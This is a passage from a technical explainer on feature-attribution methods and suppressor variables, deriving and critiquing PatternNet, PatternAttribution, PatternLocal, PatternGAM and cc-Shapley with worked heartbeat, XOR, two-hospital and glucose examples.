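E₊ is an average over the inputs that activate the neuron, and E is an average over all inputs. The numerator weights each activating input by its output minus the overall mean output. The denominator scales the result so that w·a₊ = 1. The formula for a₋ is the same, with averages over the inactive inputs. A ReLU outputs zero when its sum is negative, so the explanation uses only a₊. The fitting needs both, because otherwise the remainder could still be used to tell whether the neuron was active.

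Kindermans and colleagues say that this two-component estimator also solves the heartbeat example, but it does so only if the disturbance averages zero, because the formula does not subtract the inputs' means. If s is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the heartbeat averages 3, the linear estimator still gives (1, 0), but a₊ is about (3.4, 2.4), so the suppressor again gets a non-zero value. Centring the inputs solves the problem in this example. Inside a network, however, most inputs have already passed through a ReLU and cannot be negative, so their averages are usually above zero.

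### What PatternNet and PatternAttribution send backwards

PatternNet and PatternAttribution both work back from the output being explained to the input, as a gradient calculation does. At each neuron, the gradient calculation multiplies the value from the layer above by the neuron's weights w and passes the products to the layer below. Inactive neurons pass back nothing. PatternNet replaces w with the pattern a₊, which gives an estimate of the signal in the units of the input. For a photograph, this estimate is another coloured picture. PatternAttribution replaces w with w ⊙ a₊, the entry-by-entry product of the weights and the pattern, which gives a heat map of contributions to the output. In *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), the code for PatternAttribution is the same as the code for PatternNet except for the numbers used in the backward pass.

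PatternAttribution is also a version of deep Taylor decomposition, which divides a neuron's output among its inputs by comparing them with a reference input at which the output is zero. Choosing this reference amounts to choosing the distractor. In the heartbeat example, the reference is (3, 3) and the contributions are w ⊙ (x − d) = (1, 0). Wilming and colleagues point out that in more complex settings one can produce almost any explanation by choosing a suitable reference. Kindermans and colleagues learn the reference from data, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors for VGG-16. After that, each explanation takes about as much computation as a gradient.

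The proof that the suppressor receives no importance covers a single linear neuron and does not extend to a second layer. For example, a network without ReLUs that has two hidden neurons, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2, and output h1 − 2·h2 = x1 − x2 computes the same function as before. The output neuron's pattern is (1, 0), which correctly assigns all the importance to h1. But h1 contains s + 2d, so for this neuron the heartbeat is part of the signal. If s and d have equal variance, the pattern of h1 is (0.6, 0.4), and both methods give the heartbeat channel 40% of the importance. The activation pattern of the network as a whole would still be (1, 0).

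The cause is that the target is each hidden neuron's own output. The neuron's pattern describes what varies with that output, and the quality criterion measures only this. Deep networks often compute a disturbance in one layer to subtract it in another, and a correction confined to one neuron treats that disturbance as signal.

### The later-layer objection

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied methods that, like PatternAttribution, change the rules of the backward pass. They found that most of the resulting heat maps barely depend on the network's later layers, even though those layers determine the predicted class.

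They began with a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. It replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, from the last layer downwards, and checks whether the heat map changes. In an example with PatternAttribution, randomising the last layer of VGG-16 reversed the sign of the map but left its structure almost the same. Several other methods, including Guided Backprop and common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, had the same problem. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input, was the only modified method to pass.

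A backward pass multiplies a list of relevance scores by one matrix per layer, and a long product of matrices can push every starting list towards the same direction. Suppose each matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). After one multiplication, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are still easy to tell apart. After three, they are (14, 13) and (13, 14). Heat maps show only relative values, so the two maps would look nearly identical even though the starting lists were entirely different. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the lists converge in this way whenever the matrices contain no negative numbers, as in several forms of relevance propagation.

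PatternNet's matrices can contain negative numbers, but its correction for suppressors encourages convergence. Multiplying a neuron's weights by the covariance matrix turns them towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. With the covariances from the Gaussian example, two neurons with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have patterns only about 30 degrees apart, although their weights are at right angles. In VGG-16, nearly all the pattern matrices had one strongly dominant direction. Sixt and colleagues concede that this may be desirable for PatternNet, since its purpose is to recover the direction of the signal.

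Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution must converge, because multiplying the patterns by the weights entry by entry makes the matrices hard to analyse with known results. They started the backward pass from random lists of relevance scores and measured how similar the results were at the lower layers. PatternAttribution converged more slowly than PatternNet, but still exponentially, and the similarity reached at least 0.99 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Their analysis of why this happens rests on a single set of patterns. This is good evidence about PatternAttribution on VGG-16 but weaker evidence about other networks, especially shallow ones.

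### Replies to the objection

In the most direct reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that the randomisation test should not be used to decide which methods to discard. Several of them helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, and one of them, Klaus-Robert Müller, also co-wrote the PatternAttribution paper.

They show that a method can do well on the test by producing noise. The usual similarity measure is close to zero for two unrelated random maps, so a meaningless method would appear highly sensitive to the network's weights. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradients do well on the test.

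They also argue that a correct map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make the network respond to it. In networks with skip connections, which copy activity past a layer, even the outputs before and after randomisation can remain correlated. Binder and colleagues also blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided Backprop and several forms of relevance propagation did better on this test than gradients and Integrated Gradients.

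These arguments weaken the randomisation test but do not fully answer the objection. Noise can explain why two maps differ, but not why they are almost identical. Irrelevant grass can give two maps the same blank areas without forcing the remaining scores into the same proportions. Sixt and colleagues also kept the weights fixed and compared explanations for the correct class and a randomly chosen one. The methods that converged produced nearly the same map for both. The blurring experiment cannot show whether a map is specific to its class, because a map that outlines the only object in a photograph will highlight pixels that matter whichever class it is supposed to explain.

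*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the maps represent the input information used in the decision rather than scores for the inputs. This would make their stability less surprising, but it would also mean giving up the claim that they measure how much each pixel contributed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists failed sanity checks as a characteristic problem of modified backward passes and gives Guided Backprop as an example.

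How much the objection matters depends on the task. Sixt and colleagues mention Alzheimer's disease, where low-level features of a brain scan may be enough for the prediction and there is no other object to highlight by mistake. A photograph of a cat and a dog is harder, because the map for "cat" may also highlight the dog, which would be a false positive unrelated to suppressors.

### What a corrected map describes

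A map with fewer false positives can still describe a linear model, but it describes how the output relates to the data, not how the model computes that output. For example, the optimal classifier ignores x3, the noisy copy from the earlier comparison of standards, yet its activation pattern gives x3 a score of 1, the same as x1, because both features rise equally with the output. The classifier does use the suppressor, but the pattern gives it a score of zero.

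In the linear case, the conversion loses no information, because one can recover the weights from the pattern, the covariance matrix of the features and the variance of the output, provided that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Kindermans and colleagues likewise regard the function, the signal and the attribution as complementary descriptions of a network.

In a deep network, however, relevance scores that have converged cannot be traced back. If every starting list leads to nearly the same map, the map retains almost no information about the layers above, and no later calculation can restore it. PatternAttribution can therefore leave out some of what the network computes without reliably leaving out the suppressors. Both problems arise from applying the activation pattern separately at every layer, not from the pattern itself. PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and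 colleagues, instead applies it once, to a local surrogate of the whole network.

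## Derivation of PatternLocal, a correction for single predictions

A local surrogate is linear even when the network it approximates is not, so it has an activation pattern, as every linear model does. PatternLocal, which Gjølbye and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, calculates this pattern from real training data near the input. It does not change the network, and when the surrogate is LIME or KernelSHAP, it needs only the network's outputs.

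### The algorithm

To explain the prediction for an input x*, PatternLocal takes four steps:

1. **Simplify the inputs.** A function h turns each input into a shorter list of features, such as one value for each patch of an image. It can also leave the inputs unchanged.
2. **Fit a local surrogate.** LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient method supplies the weights w of a linear model that imitates the network around x*.
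3. **Apply the surrogate to real data.** For every training input x, the surrogate gives an output ỹ = w·h(x). A kernel gives x a weight Π(x) that shrinks with its distance from x*.
4. **Regress the features on the surrogate's output.** The regression uses the kernel weights, and its coefficients are the explanation.

PatternLocal stops using LIME's artificial copies of x* after the second step, because blanking out patches at random destroys the correlations between patches that a pattern depends on. Only real inputs show how a suppressor varies with the feature whose noise it helps remove.

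The regression finds the coefficients u that minimise

E[Π(x) · ‖h(x) − u·ỹ‖²] + λ·Q(u)

Here E is an average over the training data. The first term is the weighted squared error from predicting each feature as a multiple of the surrogate's output. The second penalises large coefficients, with a strength of λ. If Q is the sum of the squared coefficients, as in ridge regression, the solution is

a = Cov_Π(h(x), ỹ) / (Var_Π(ỹ) + λ)

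The subscript Π means that the covariance and variance use the kernel weights. With equal weights and no penalty, the formula gives the surrogate's ordinary activation pattern.

Gjølbye and colleagues include the penalty to keep the estimates stable when data are sparse, but the ridge version does not usefully do this. It adds λ to a denominator that all the features share, which shrinks the whole explanation by one factor, and they then undo the shrinkage by rescaling each map to a fixed range. Their other option, a lasso penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, does change the map. It reduces the size of every covariance by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to zero, which can remove a faint false positive but also a weakly informative feature.

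The formula also assumes that the features and the surrogate's output have zero mean under the kernel weights. The objective has no intercept, so without this assumption its solution contains averages of products instead of covariances. An implementation therefore has to subtract the kernel-weighted means. Subtracting the mean of the whole data set is not enough, because the inputs near x* have a mean close to x*. If only that overall mean is subtracted and the kernel is very narrow, all the inputs with significant weight look like x* and have nearly the same surrogate output, so the regression generally returns a scaled copy of x* as the explanation.

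The surrogate and the training data must also express the features in the same units. In LIME's usual version for images, a coefficient is the effect of keeping a patch instead of blanking it out, so it already includes the patch's value. Applied to the heartbeat readings of 4 and 3, with zero as the blank, this version gives coefficients of 4 and −3. Multiplying them by the raw training readings gives

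4·x1 − 3·x2 = 4s + d

This still contains the heartbeat. If s and d have equal variance, the heartbeat channel gets a fifth of the first channel's score. Dividing the training readings by 4 and 3 beforehand restores the correct output, x1 − x2, and brings the heartbeat channel's score back to zero.

### Why the regression uses the surrogate's output

Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate rather than the true labels that normally come with the training data, because regressing the features on the labels would explain the task and not the model. Suppose one network diagnoses a disease from the diseased tissue and another from a watermark on the scan. With the same training data and kernel, regressing on the labels would give both networks the same explanation.

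Regressing on the network's own output would avoid this problem, but it would fail on XOR problems unless the kernel were narrow. Over the whole population, the output of a good XOR classifier has no covariance with either of the two relevant features. The surrogate's output does covary with them, because it extends the network's behaviour near x* linearly. PatternLocal can therefore use training inputs far from x* without losing the direction in which the network responds near x*. However, far from x* the surrogate's output may bear little relation to the network's prediction.

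PatternLocal also inherits any mistakes in the surrogate. If LIME fits the network badly around x*, the regression produces a pattern for the wrong linear model.

### The XOR example

Gjølbye and colleagues demonstrate the correction on an XOR problem with a suppressor. The features are

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The signals s1 and s2 and the disturbance d are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. The signals have a variance of 1 and the disturbance has a variance of σd². The label is 1 if s1 and s2 have the same sign and −1 if their signs differ. A classifier can recover both signals exactly and multiply them:

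f = (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) = s1·s2

The sign of f is the label. Since a sign jumps from −1 to 1 and has no useful gradient, the paper replaces it with a steep but smooth curve. This multiplies the gradient by a positive number that is the same for all three features, so only the gradient of f matters for comparing them. At a given input, it is

w1 = x2 + x3 = s2

w2 = x1 − x3 = s1

w3 = x1 − x2 − 2·x3 = s1 − s2

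For example, if s1 is 2 and s2 is 0.5, the weights are (0.5, 2, 1.5), so the suppressor x3 gets three times the weight of x1.

The weights always satisfy w1 − w2 + w3 = 0. When the disturbance d rises by 1, x1 and x3 rise by 1 and x2 falls by 1, so the surrogate's output changes by w1 − w2 + w3. This change is zero because the classifier cancels the disturbance.

The covariances of x3 with the three features are σd², −σd² and σd². Its covariance with the surrogate's output is therefore

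Cov(x3, ỹ) = σd²·(w1 − w2 + w3) = 0

The same calculation gives covariances of w1 for x1 and w2 for x2. The pattern is proportional to (w1, w2, 0), which is (0.5, 2, 0) for the input above. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave x3 substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

A single pattern for the whole classifier would miss x1 and x2, just as it would miss the two light switches. PatternLocal can give x1 and x2 importance because the output rises or falls with each of them near a particular input.

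The proof holds only if the classifier cancels the disturbance completely. Suppose σd² is 1 and the weights are (1, 0, −0.8) instead of (1, 0, −1). The surrogate's output is then s1 + 0.2·d, and x3 gets a sixth of x1's score. Activation patterns have the same weakness for imperfect linear models.

The disturbance must also show up in the covariances. This condition fails for the encrypted message from the earlier comparison with a staircase light. If the transmitted bit and the key are each −1 or 1, the message is their product. At the input (1, 1), the gradient of the product is (1, 1). The bit and the key are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so converting the weights into a pattern leaves them equal, and the key gets as much importance as the transmitted bit. PatternLocal removes suppressors that a network adds or subtracts, but it has no general way to detect one that the network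 multiplies.

### The claim about isotropic kernels

According to Gjølbye and colleagues, x3 gets a score of zero with any isotropic kernel, meaning one whose weights depend only on the distance from x*. However, their proof uses the covariances of the whole population, and weighting the inputs by distance changes those covariances. The appendix to the May 2025 version of the paper also uses the population covariances in place of the weighted ones, and it does not discuss the kernel's width.

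Because the features in the example are Gaussian, one can calculate the correct covariances for a Gaussian kernel, which gives an input the weight exp(−‖x − x*‖²/2h²). Multiplying the density of the data by this kernel produces another Gaussian, whose covariance matrix is

(Σ⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹

Here Σ is the population covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. The results that follow from this formula are an independent check and do not come from the paper.

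For σd² = 1 and the input x* = (0, 1, 0), where s1 = 0, s2 = 1 and d = 0, the surrogate's weights are (1, 0, −1), so its output is x1 − x3. In the whole population, the covariance of x3 with x1 and the variance of x3 are both 1, so they cancel. With h² = 1, the covariance falls to 1/6 but the variance only to 1/3. The covariance of x3 with the surrogate's output is then 1/6 − 1/3 = −1/6, compared with 5/12 for x1, so the suppressor's score is 40% of the first feature's in magnitude.

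For any width, the size of the suppressor's score as a share of the first feature's is

(h² + 1) / (h⁴ + 3h² + 1)

The table gives the full patterns. Its last column shows the weighted share of inputs selected by the kernel for which the sign of the surrogate's output matches the true label.

| Kernel variance h² | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Score for x3 (suppressor) | Size of x3's score relative to x1's | Surrogate matches the label |
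|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.46 | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 | −0.29 | 40% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.07 | −0.08 | 8% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1% | 50% |
| Equal weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The claim is therefore true only in the limit of an infinitely wide kernel. As the kernel narrows, the weighted covariance matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and the pattern approaches the surrogate's weights, up to scale. So with a very narrow kernel, PatternLocal gives the suppressor the same relative importance as the method it is meant to correct. The near-zero scores in the paper's simulation are expected if the kernel is wide compared with the spread of the data.

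The suppressor comes back because x1 is a collider: the signal s1 and the disturbance d are separate causes of it. An isotropic kernel gives more weight to inputs with x1 near a particular value. Among those inputs, a high disturbance tends to go with a low signal, so d becomes negatively associated with the surrogate's output.

Stronger disturbances need wider kernels. Raising the variance of d from 1 to 9 increases the suppressor's relative score at h² = 10 from 8% to 33%, and h² has to be about 100 to bring it back down to 8%. For wide kernels, the relative score is roughly σd²/h². The error also varies between inputs because, for a given kernel, the suppressor's covariance with the surrogate's output is proportional to w3 = s1 − s2, which is zero wherever the two signals are equal.

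A different kernel, one that measures distance only in x1 − x3 and x2 + x3, which equal the two signals, would give the suppressor a score of zero at any width. Its selection of inputs would not depend on the disturbance d, so d would remain independent of both signals. But this kernel is not isotropic, and choosing it requires knowing in advance which combinations of features are free of the disturbance, knowledge that would make PatternLocal almost unnecessary for finding the suppressor.

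### Locality and suppression

In the XOR example, no kernel width gives both an accurate local surrogate and a low score for the suppressor. At h² = 0.1, the surrogate predicts the label almost perfectly among the selected inputs, but the suppressor's score is nearly as large as that of x1. At h² = 10, the suppressor has mostly vanished from the explanation, but the surrogate predicts little better than chance. At this width, the pattern describes how the features vary with a linear score that matches the network's behaviour only in a small part of the data.

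This matters less if the surrogate and the regression use different kernel widths. The paper's formulas use a single kernel for both, but in their experiments Gjølbye and colleagues set separate bandwidths for LIME and the regression. A narrow kernel for LIME keeps the weights faithful to the network near x*, while a wide one for the regression preserves the correlations that cancel the disturbance. This combination is best for the XOR example, because the features are correlated the same way everywhere and only the network's response to them changes.

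A wide kernel causes errors of its own when the correlations differ between parts of the data. Suppose two hospitals record the brain signal and the heartbeat, but in the second hospital the first channel records the heartbeat with the opposite sign:

Hospital A: x1 = s + d, x2 = d

Hospital B: x1 = s − d, x2 = d

A network that also receives the hospital as an input can subtract x2 in hospital A and add it in hospital B. For a patient in hospital A, its weights on the two channels are (1, −1). If s and d have a variance of 1, the data from hospital A give the correct pattern, (1, 0). If we pool equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, the two channels are uncorrelated and the pattern is proportional to (2, −1), so the suppressor's score is half the size of the informative channel's. The kernel would have to separate the hospitals while staying wide within each one. A distance-based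 kernel does this only if the difference between the hospitals dominates the distance.

The number of features further limits the choice of kernel width. In many dimensions, inputs that are similar in most respects can still be far apart, so a narrow kernel leaves almost no data. The effective sample size measures this loss as the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. With 100 independent features of variance 1, a kernel with h² = 1 reduces the effective sample to less than a millionth of the data set, even for an input at the centre of the data. With h² = 10, about two thirds remain. For an image with thousands of pixels, a usable kernel has to be wide unless the simplification removes most of the features. A wide kernel helps against suppressors, but it makes the regression barely local.

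Gjølbye and colleagues chose the kernel width by trying values from 0.5 to 30 and comparing the resulting maps with known answers. A user with real data does not have those answers, but can recalculate the explanation with several widths and look for features whose scores change. A score that shrinks steadily as the kernel widens, as the score for x3 does in the table, may belong to a suppressor. This is only a hint, because in the two-hospital example the suppressor's score grows when the kernel becomes wide enough to include both hospitals.

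### The training data it needs

LIME needs only the input and access to the network to explain a prediction. PatternLocal also needs representative training data for every explanation, including enough examples near the input. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult when data are private or scarce. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may not receive the company's training scans. It could use its own patients' scans, since the regression does not need labels, but it would need enough of them to estimate the correlations.

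Like Martin and Haufe's causal Shapley values, the method assumes that a feature means roughly the same thing in every case. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this reasonable for medical images taken from standard views but doubtful for ordinary photographs. In brain scans with a common orientation, a given patch usually shows the same region, so its correlation with another patch reflects a relationship between brain regions. In photographs, patches are correlated mainly because neighbouring patches tend to look alike.

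These correlations can add false positives that the surrogate did not have. Suppose a network identifies a dog from one patch and ignores the patch beside it, which shows only grass. The surrogate's weights are (1, 0). If the two patches have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 across the training photographs, the pattern is (1, 0.9), and the grass gets almost as much importance as the dog. The grass in this photograph contains no information about the dog, and its score comes from other photographs in which both patches showed the same object. A score of 0.9 would be defensible for a blood test that duplicates another, because the second test is informative about the same thing.

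Images still need to be aligned after they are simplified. Superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, usually follow the outlines of objects in the image being explained. PatternLocal has to apply the same patches to every training image, where they may cut across unrelated objects. A regular grid is not fitted to any one image, but a grid square still has no fixed meaning if objects are in different places from one photograph to the next.

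## Derivations for additive models and for Shapley values with causal knowledge

PatternLocal needs a surrogate and a kernel because a network has no single set of weights to correct. A generalised additive model (GAM) is also non-linear, but it keeps the features separate, so one correction can cover the whole model. It passes each feature through its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

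Here β is a constant, and the link function g relates the sum to the expected value of the target. For a yes-or-no target, g is usually the logarithm of the odds, so the sum can take any value while the predicted probability stays between 0 and 1. In early GAMs, the curves were fitted with splines, which join polynomial pieces smoothly, or with decision trees. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) describes neural additive models, in which each curve is instead learned by a small neural network.

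Many researchers consider GAMs interpretable without any attribution method because each feature has a simple one-dimensional relationship with the output (*InstaSHAP*, 2025). A user can plot the curve for age and see how age affects the prediction.

### A steep curve for a suppressor

In the heartbeat example, the best GAM has the curves f1(x1) = x1 and f2(x2) = −x2, which are equally steep although the second channel contains only heartbeat. The Gaussian classifier has the same problem. With a correlation of 0.8 and standard deviations of 1, the log odds that the label is 1 are

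η = 5.56·x1 − 4.44·x2

These straight lines are the correct curves, so neither more data nor a more flexible network would flatten the second one. The second curve shows only how the output changes when x2 rises and x1 stays fixed. The label is 1 half the time at every value of x2, but a user would probably read the curve as evidence that the label is less likely to be 1 when x2 is high.

### PatternGAM

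Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extended the activation pattern to GAMs and called the resulting method PatternGAM. The derivation treats each curve's value, fi(xi), as a new feature. The model is linear in these new features, with a weight of 1 on each, provided that one measures its output on the link scale. On the probability scale, the output would no longer be a sum. As in the linear case, one writes each new feature as a multiple of the output plus a remainder:

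fi(xi) = ai·η + ci + ei

The remainder ei must be uncorrelated with η, which gives

ai = Cov(fi(xi), η) / Var(η)

In the Gaussian example, the score is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. If the model has only single-feature curves, the scores add up to 1, because the curves' covariances with η add up to the variance of η. Each score is therefore a share of the output's variance, although it can be negative.

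These shares depend on how large the model happened to make each curve. Suppose two blood tests are exact duplicates, and training gives one a slope of 0.9 and the other a slope of 0.1. Their scores are then 0.9 and 0.1, even though they are equally informative. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in a slide presentation with the same title as the paper, therefore add a step that puts the curves on a common scale. A logistic regression with a single input, the curve's value, produces a new curve:

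new fi(xi) = bi·fi(xi) + di

Martin and Haufe describe this kind of correction as refitting one feature at a time to the target. The table shows the result in the Gaussian example.

| | x1 | x2 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the original curve | 5.56 | −4.44 |
| Covariance score a | 1 | 0 |
| Refit factor b | 0.36 | 0 |
| Slope of the refitted curve | 2 | 0 |

The refitted curve for x1 is less steep because x1 is less informative alone than with its noise removed. Clark and colleagues give each feature a single importance score, the standard deviation of its refitted curve. This is 2.8 for x1 and 0 for x2, compared with 7.9 and 4.4 respectively for the original curves.

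### How the two scores fail

Clark and colleagues list both the covariance score and the refitted curve as having the statistical association property. The proof for the refitted curve is short. If a feature is independent of the target, so is any function of it, and regressing the target on that function gives a slope of zero, apart from sampling error. This holds however badly the original model fits.

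The covariance score needs a good model. If the weights in the Gaussian example are in the ratio 1 to −0.4 instead of 1 to −0.8, the output still contains noise shared with the suppressor x2, which gets a score of −0.11. But the covariance score improves on the linear activation pattern when a model ignores a feature. A classifier that uses only x1 gives x2 a flat curve, whose covariance with the output is zero, whereas the linear pattern gave x2 a score of 0.40.

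The refit largely gives up this connection to the model. Suppose imperfect training leaves x3, the poor copy of x1, with a slope of 0.01. Fitted on its own, x3 has a slope of 1 if its extra noise has the same variance as the noise in x1. The refit therefore multiplies the curve by 100, and a feature that the model barely uses ends up with half the slope of x1. If the slope had been exactly zero, scaling would have left the curve flat. When the curves are straight lines, any two models that use the same features get identical refitted curves, however differently they weight those features. Gjølbye and colleagues avoided this problem in PatternLocal by regressing on the surrogate's output instead of the labels.

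The refit can also miss an informative feature, because it can stretch, flip or shift a curve but cannot change its shape. For example, let

s = d + e

x1 = s + d²

x2 = d

Here d and e are independent and symmetric around zero, and s is the target. The model x1 − x2² recovers s exactly, so the curve for x2 is an upside-down parabola. However, the average of s rises linearly with x2. Rescaling the parabola does not help to predict this line, so the refitted curve is flat and the covariance score is also zero. The statistical association property permits this false negative because it restricts only false positives.

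### Pairs of features and polynomial models

A GAM with only single-feature curves cannot represent the staircase light, which depends on two switches together. Many GAMs therefore add terms of the form fjk(xj, xk), which a user can still inspect as a heat map. A model with 100 features has 4,950 possible pairs. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced a fast way to rank them and include only the most promising. On the data sets tested, the resulting models were almost as accurate as the best unrestricted ones.

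Clark and colleagues also treat pairs, and they propose a related method, PatternQLR, for polynomial models, which add up powers and products of features. The covariance formula extends naturally to such terms, because each one is a component of the output, just as a single curve is. The XOR example with a suppressor shows how this can work, although the calculation here is an illustration and does not come from their paper. Multiplying out the classifier's output gives a polynomial:

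(x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) = x1·x2 + x1·x3 − x2·x3 − x3²

The output equals s1·s2. The term x1·x3 equals s1·d + d², which does not covary with s1·s2 because s2 has mean zero and is independent of both s1 and d. The other two terms that contain x3 do not covary with the output for similar reasons. The term x1·x2 equals s1·s2 plus parts that do not covary with the output, so its score is 1.

The pair of informative features therefore receives all the importance, and terms with the suppressor receive none. PatternLocal reached this result only with a very wide kernel, whereas the polynomial uses no kernel. But the model must be a sum of such terms and must cancel the disturbance completely.

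The scores also depend on how the model is divided into terms. The heartbeat model can be written as two curves, x1 and −x2, with scores of 1 and 0, or as a single pair term, x1 − x2, with a score of 1. The predictions are identical, but the second version does not show that one of the features is a suppressor. A sensible convention is to use pair terms only for what single-feature curves cannot express. Even then, correlated features can let different curves produce almost the same predictions, and *Curve Your Enthusiasm* proposes a training penalty against this. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) identify several such ambiguities in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* and urge caution in calling GAMs interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

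### When the network is not additive

Applying PatternGAM to an ordinary network would first require approximating the network with an additive model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) calculates how much this loses when the features are independent. The best additive approximation captures a fixed share of the variance in the network's output, and the rest lies entirely in interactions, which no choice of curves can recover. Explaining a complex model additively therefore loses the same information as training an additive model, but the complex model can still use the interactions to predict.

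For the staircase light, this share can be very small. If the first switch is up half the time and the second 60% of the time, single-feature curves account for only 4% of the variance in whether the light is on. If both switches are up half the time, the curves account for none of it.

Assuming independent features is a poor fit for this topic, since a suppressor helps only through its relation to another feature. But the XOR classifier with a suppressor, whose features are dependent, also has no additive part. Its average output is zero at every value of x1, x2 or x3, so its best additive approximation is a constant. PatternGAM would have only flat curves to correct, although the classifier is perfectly accurate. Adding pair terms solves the problem here, but not for a network that combines three or more features in a way that pairs cannot express.

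### Suppression as collider bias

The method of Martin and Haufe, cc-Shapley ("causal context Shapley"), does not need an additive model. Their simplest example is a blood test for diabetes on patients who ignored the instruction not to eat breakfast:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

Here G is the glucose reading and C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, which averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest. U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes, so C is a suppressor. A doctor who knows C can use it to correct the glucose reading.

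G is a collider in the causal diagram because arrows run into it from both C and Y. Selecting patients by their reading therefore creates an association between its two causes. Across all patients, those with and without diabetes ate the same amount on average, but among patients with a reading of 140, those with diabetes ate 49 on average and those without ate 99. The high reading in patients without diabetes came mostly from breakfast. Selecting on a consequence of the reading, such as a "high glucose" flag in the record, would have a similar effect.

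In this account, suppression and collider bias are the same phenomenon. A model that receives both features learns the association between C and diabetes within each value of G. It therefore correctly lowers the probability of diabetes when C is high, but an attribution method may then suggest that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

If two variables are linked through a common cause or an intermediate variable, observing that third variable removes their association instead of creating one.

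### Changing the Shapley value function

The version of Shapley values that Martin and Haufe start from concerns the target itself and not a particular network. The effect of learning feature Xj when a set S of other features is already known is

E[Y | Xj, S] − E[Y | S]

The Shapley value averages this difference over all possible sets S, with the usual weights. In cc-Shapley, each difference becomes

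E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The notation do(S) means that the features in S are set by intervention, which deletes all arrows into them from the diagram, while Xj is still only observed. If Xj were also set by intervention, as in the do-Shapley values of Jung and colleagues (2022), neither feature in the breakfast example would get any importance, because neither the reading nor the breakfast causes diabetes.

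Take a patient with a reading of 140 who ate 80. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities of diabetes:

- with nothing known: 15%
- from the breakfast alone: 15%
- from the reading alone: 61%
- from both: 37%

Averaging over the two orders of learning gives the ordinary Shapley values:

Reading: ½(0.61 − 0.15) + ½(0.37 − 0.15) = 0.34

Breakfast: ½(0.15 − 0.15) + ½(0.37 − 0.61) = −0.12

The reading's value stays the same in cc-Shapley. The only other feature, the breakfast, has no incoming arrows to delete, so setting it to 80 gives the same probability as observing it. The breakfast's value does change, because setting the reading to 140 by hand disconnects the reading from both diabetes and breakfast. The probability of diabetes is then 15% whatever the patient ate, and the breakfast's value becomes ½·0 + ½·0 = 0.

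The explanation still reflects the model's use of breakfast, but now as part of the importance of the reading, which breakfast helps to interpret. Another patient with a reading of 140 who had eaten only 40 would almost certainly have diabetes, and the value for the reading would rise from 0.34 to 0.66.

The drawback is that the cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the prediction. The ordinary values of 0.34 and −0.12 add up to 0.22, the difference between 37% and 15%, but the cc-Shapley values add up to 0.34. Martin and Haufe accept this because the correction depends on treating the feature under study differently from the others.

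### Causal knowledge and wrong diagrams

The method needs a causal diagram showing the direction of every arrow among the features and the target. It also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of them, which Martin and Haufe call an oversimplification in most cases. Given the diagram, they estimate how each variable depends on its direct causes, simulate data in which the features in S have been set by hand, and train models on the simulated data. Eight features already give 1,024 combinations of a feature and a set S, and the method as described trains two models for each.

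An algorithm can sometimes recover the causal diagram from data. Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and recovered each diagram with DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that relies on non-Gaussian noise. They then examined how adding a second feature changed the first one's regression coefficient. When the second feature was mainly a collider between the first and the target, observing it often changed the coefficient substantially, while setting it by intervention left the coefficient close to its value in a regression on the first feature alone. The systems were designed to meet the algorithm's assumptions, so they give little indication of how often it would succeed on medical data.

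Martin and Haufe do not test the effect of a wrong diagram, but one can calculate it for the breakfast example. Suppose a researcher mistakenly draws both breakfast and the reading as causes of diabetes and keeps the arrow from breakfast to the reading. Under this diagram, setting everyone's reading to 140 would leave their breakfasts unchanged and give about 73% of them diabetes. For those who ate 80, the figure is still 37%. Breakfast's value is then half the difference, −0.18, a larger false positive than the ordinary Shapley value of −0.12.

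One of the paper's lemmas implies that this diagram would give the ordinary value. However, the lemma omits the case in which the feature under study is a common cause of the other feature and the target. Testing the data for independence cannot refute the wrong diagram, because a diagram with arrows between all three variables does not require any of them to be independent.

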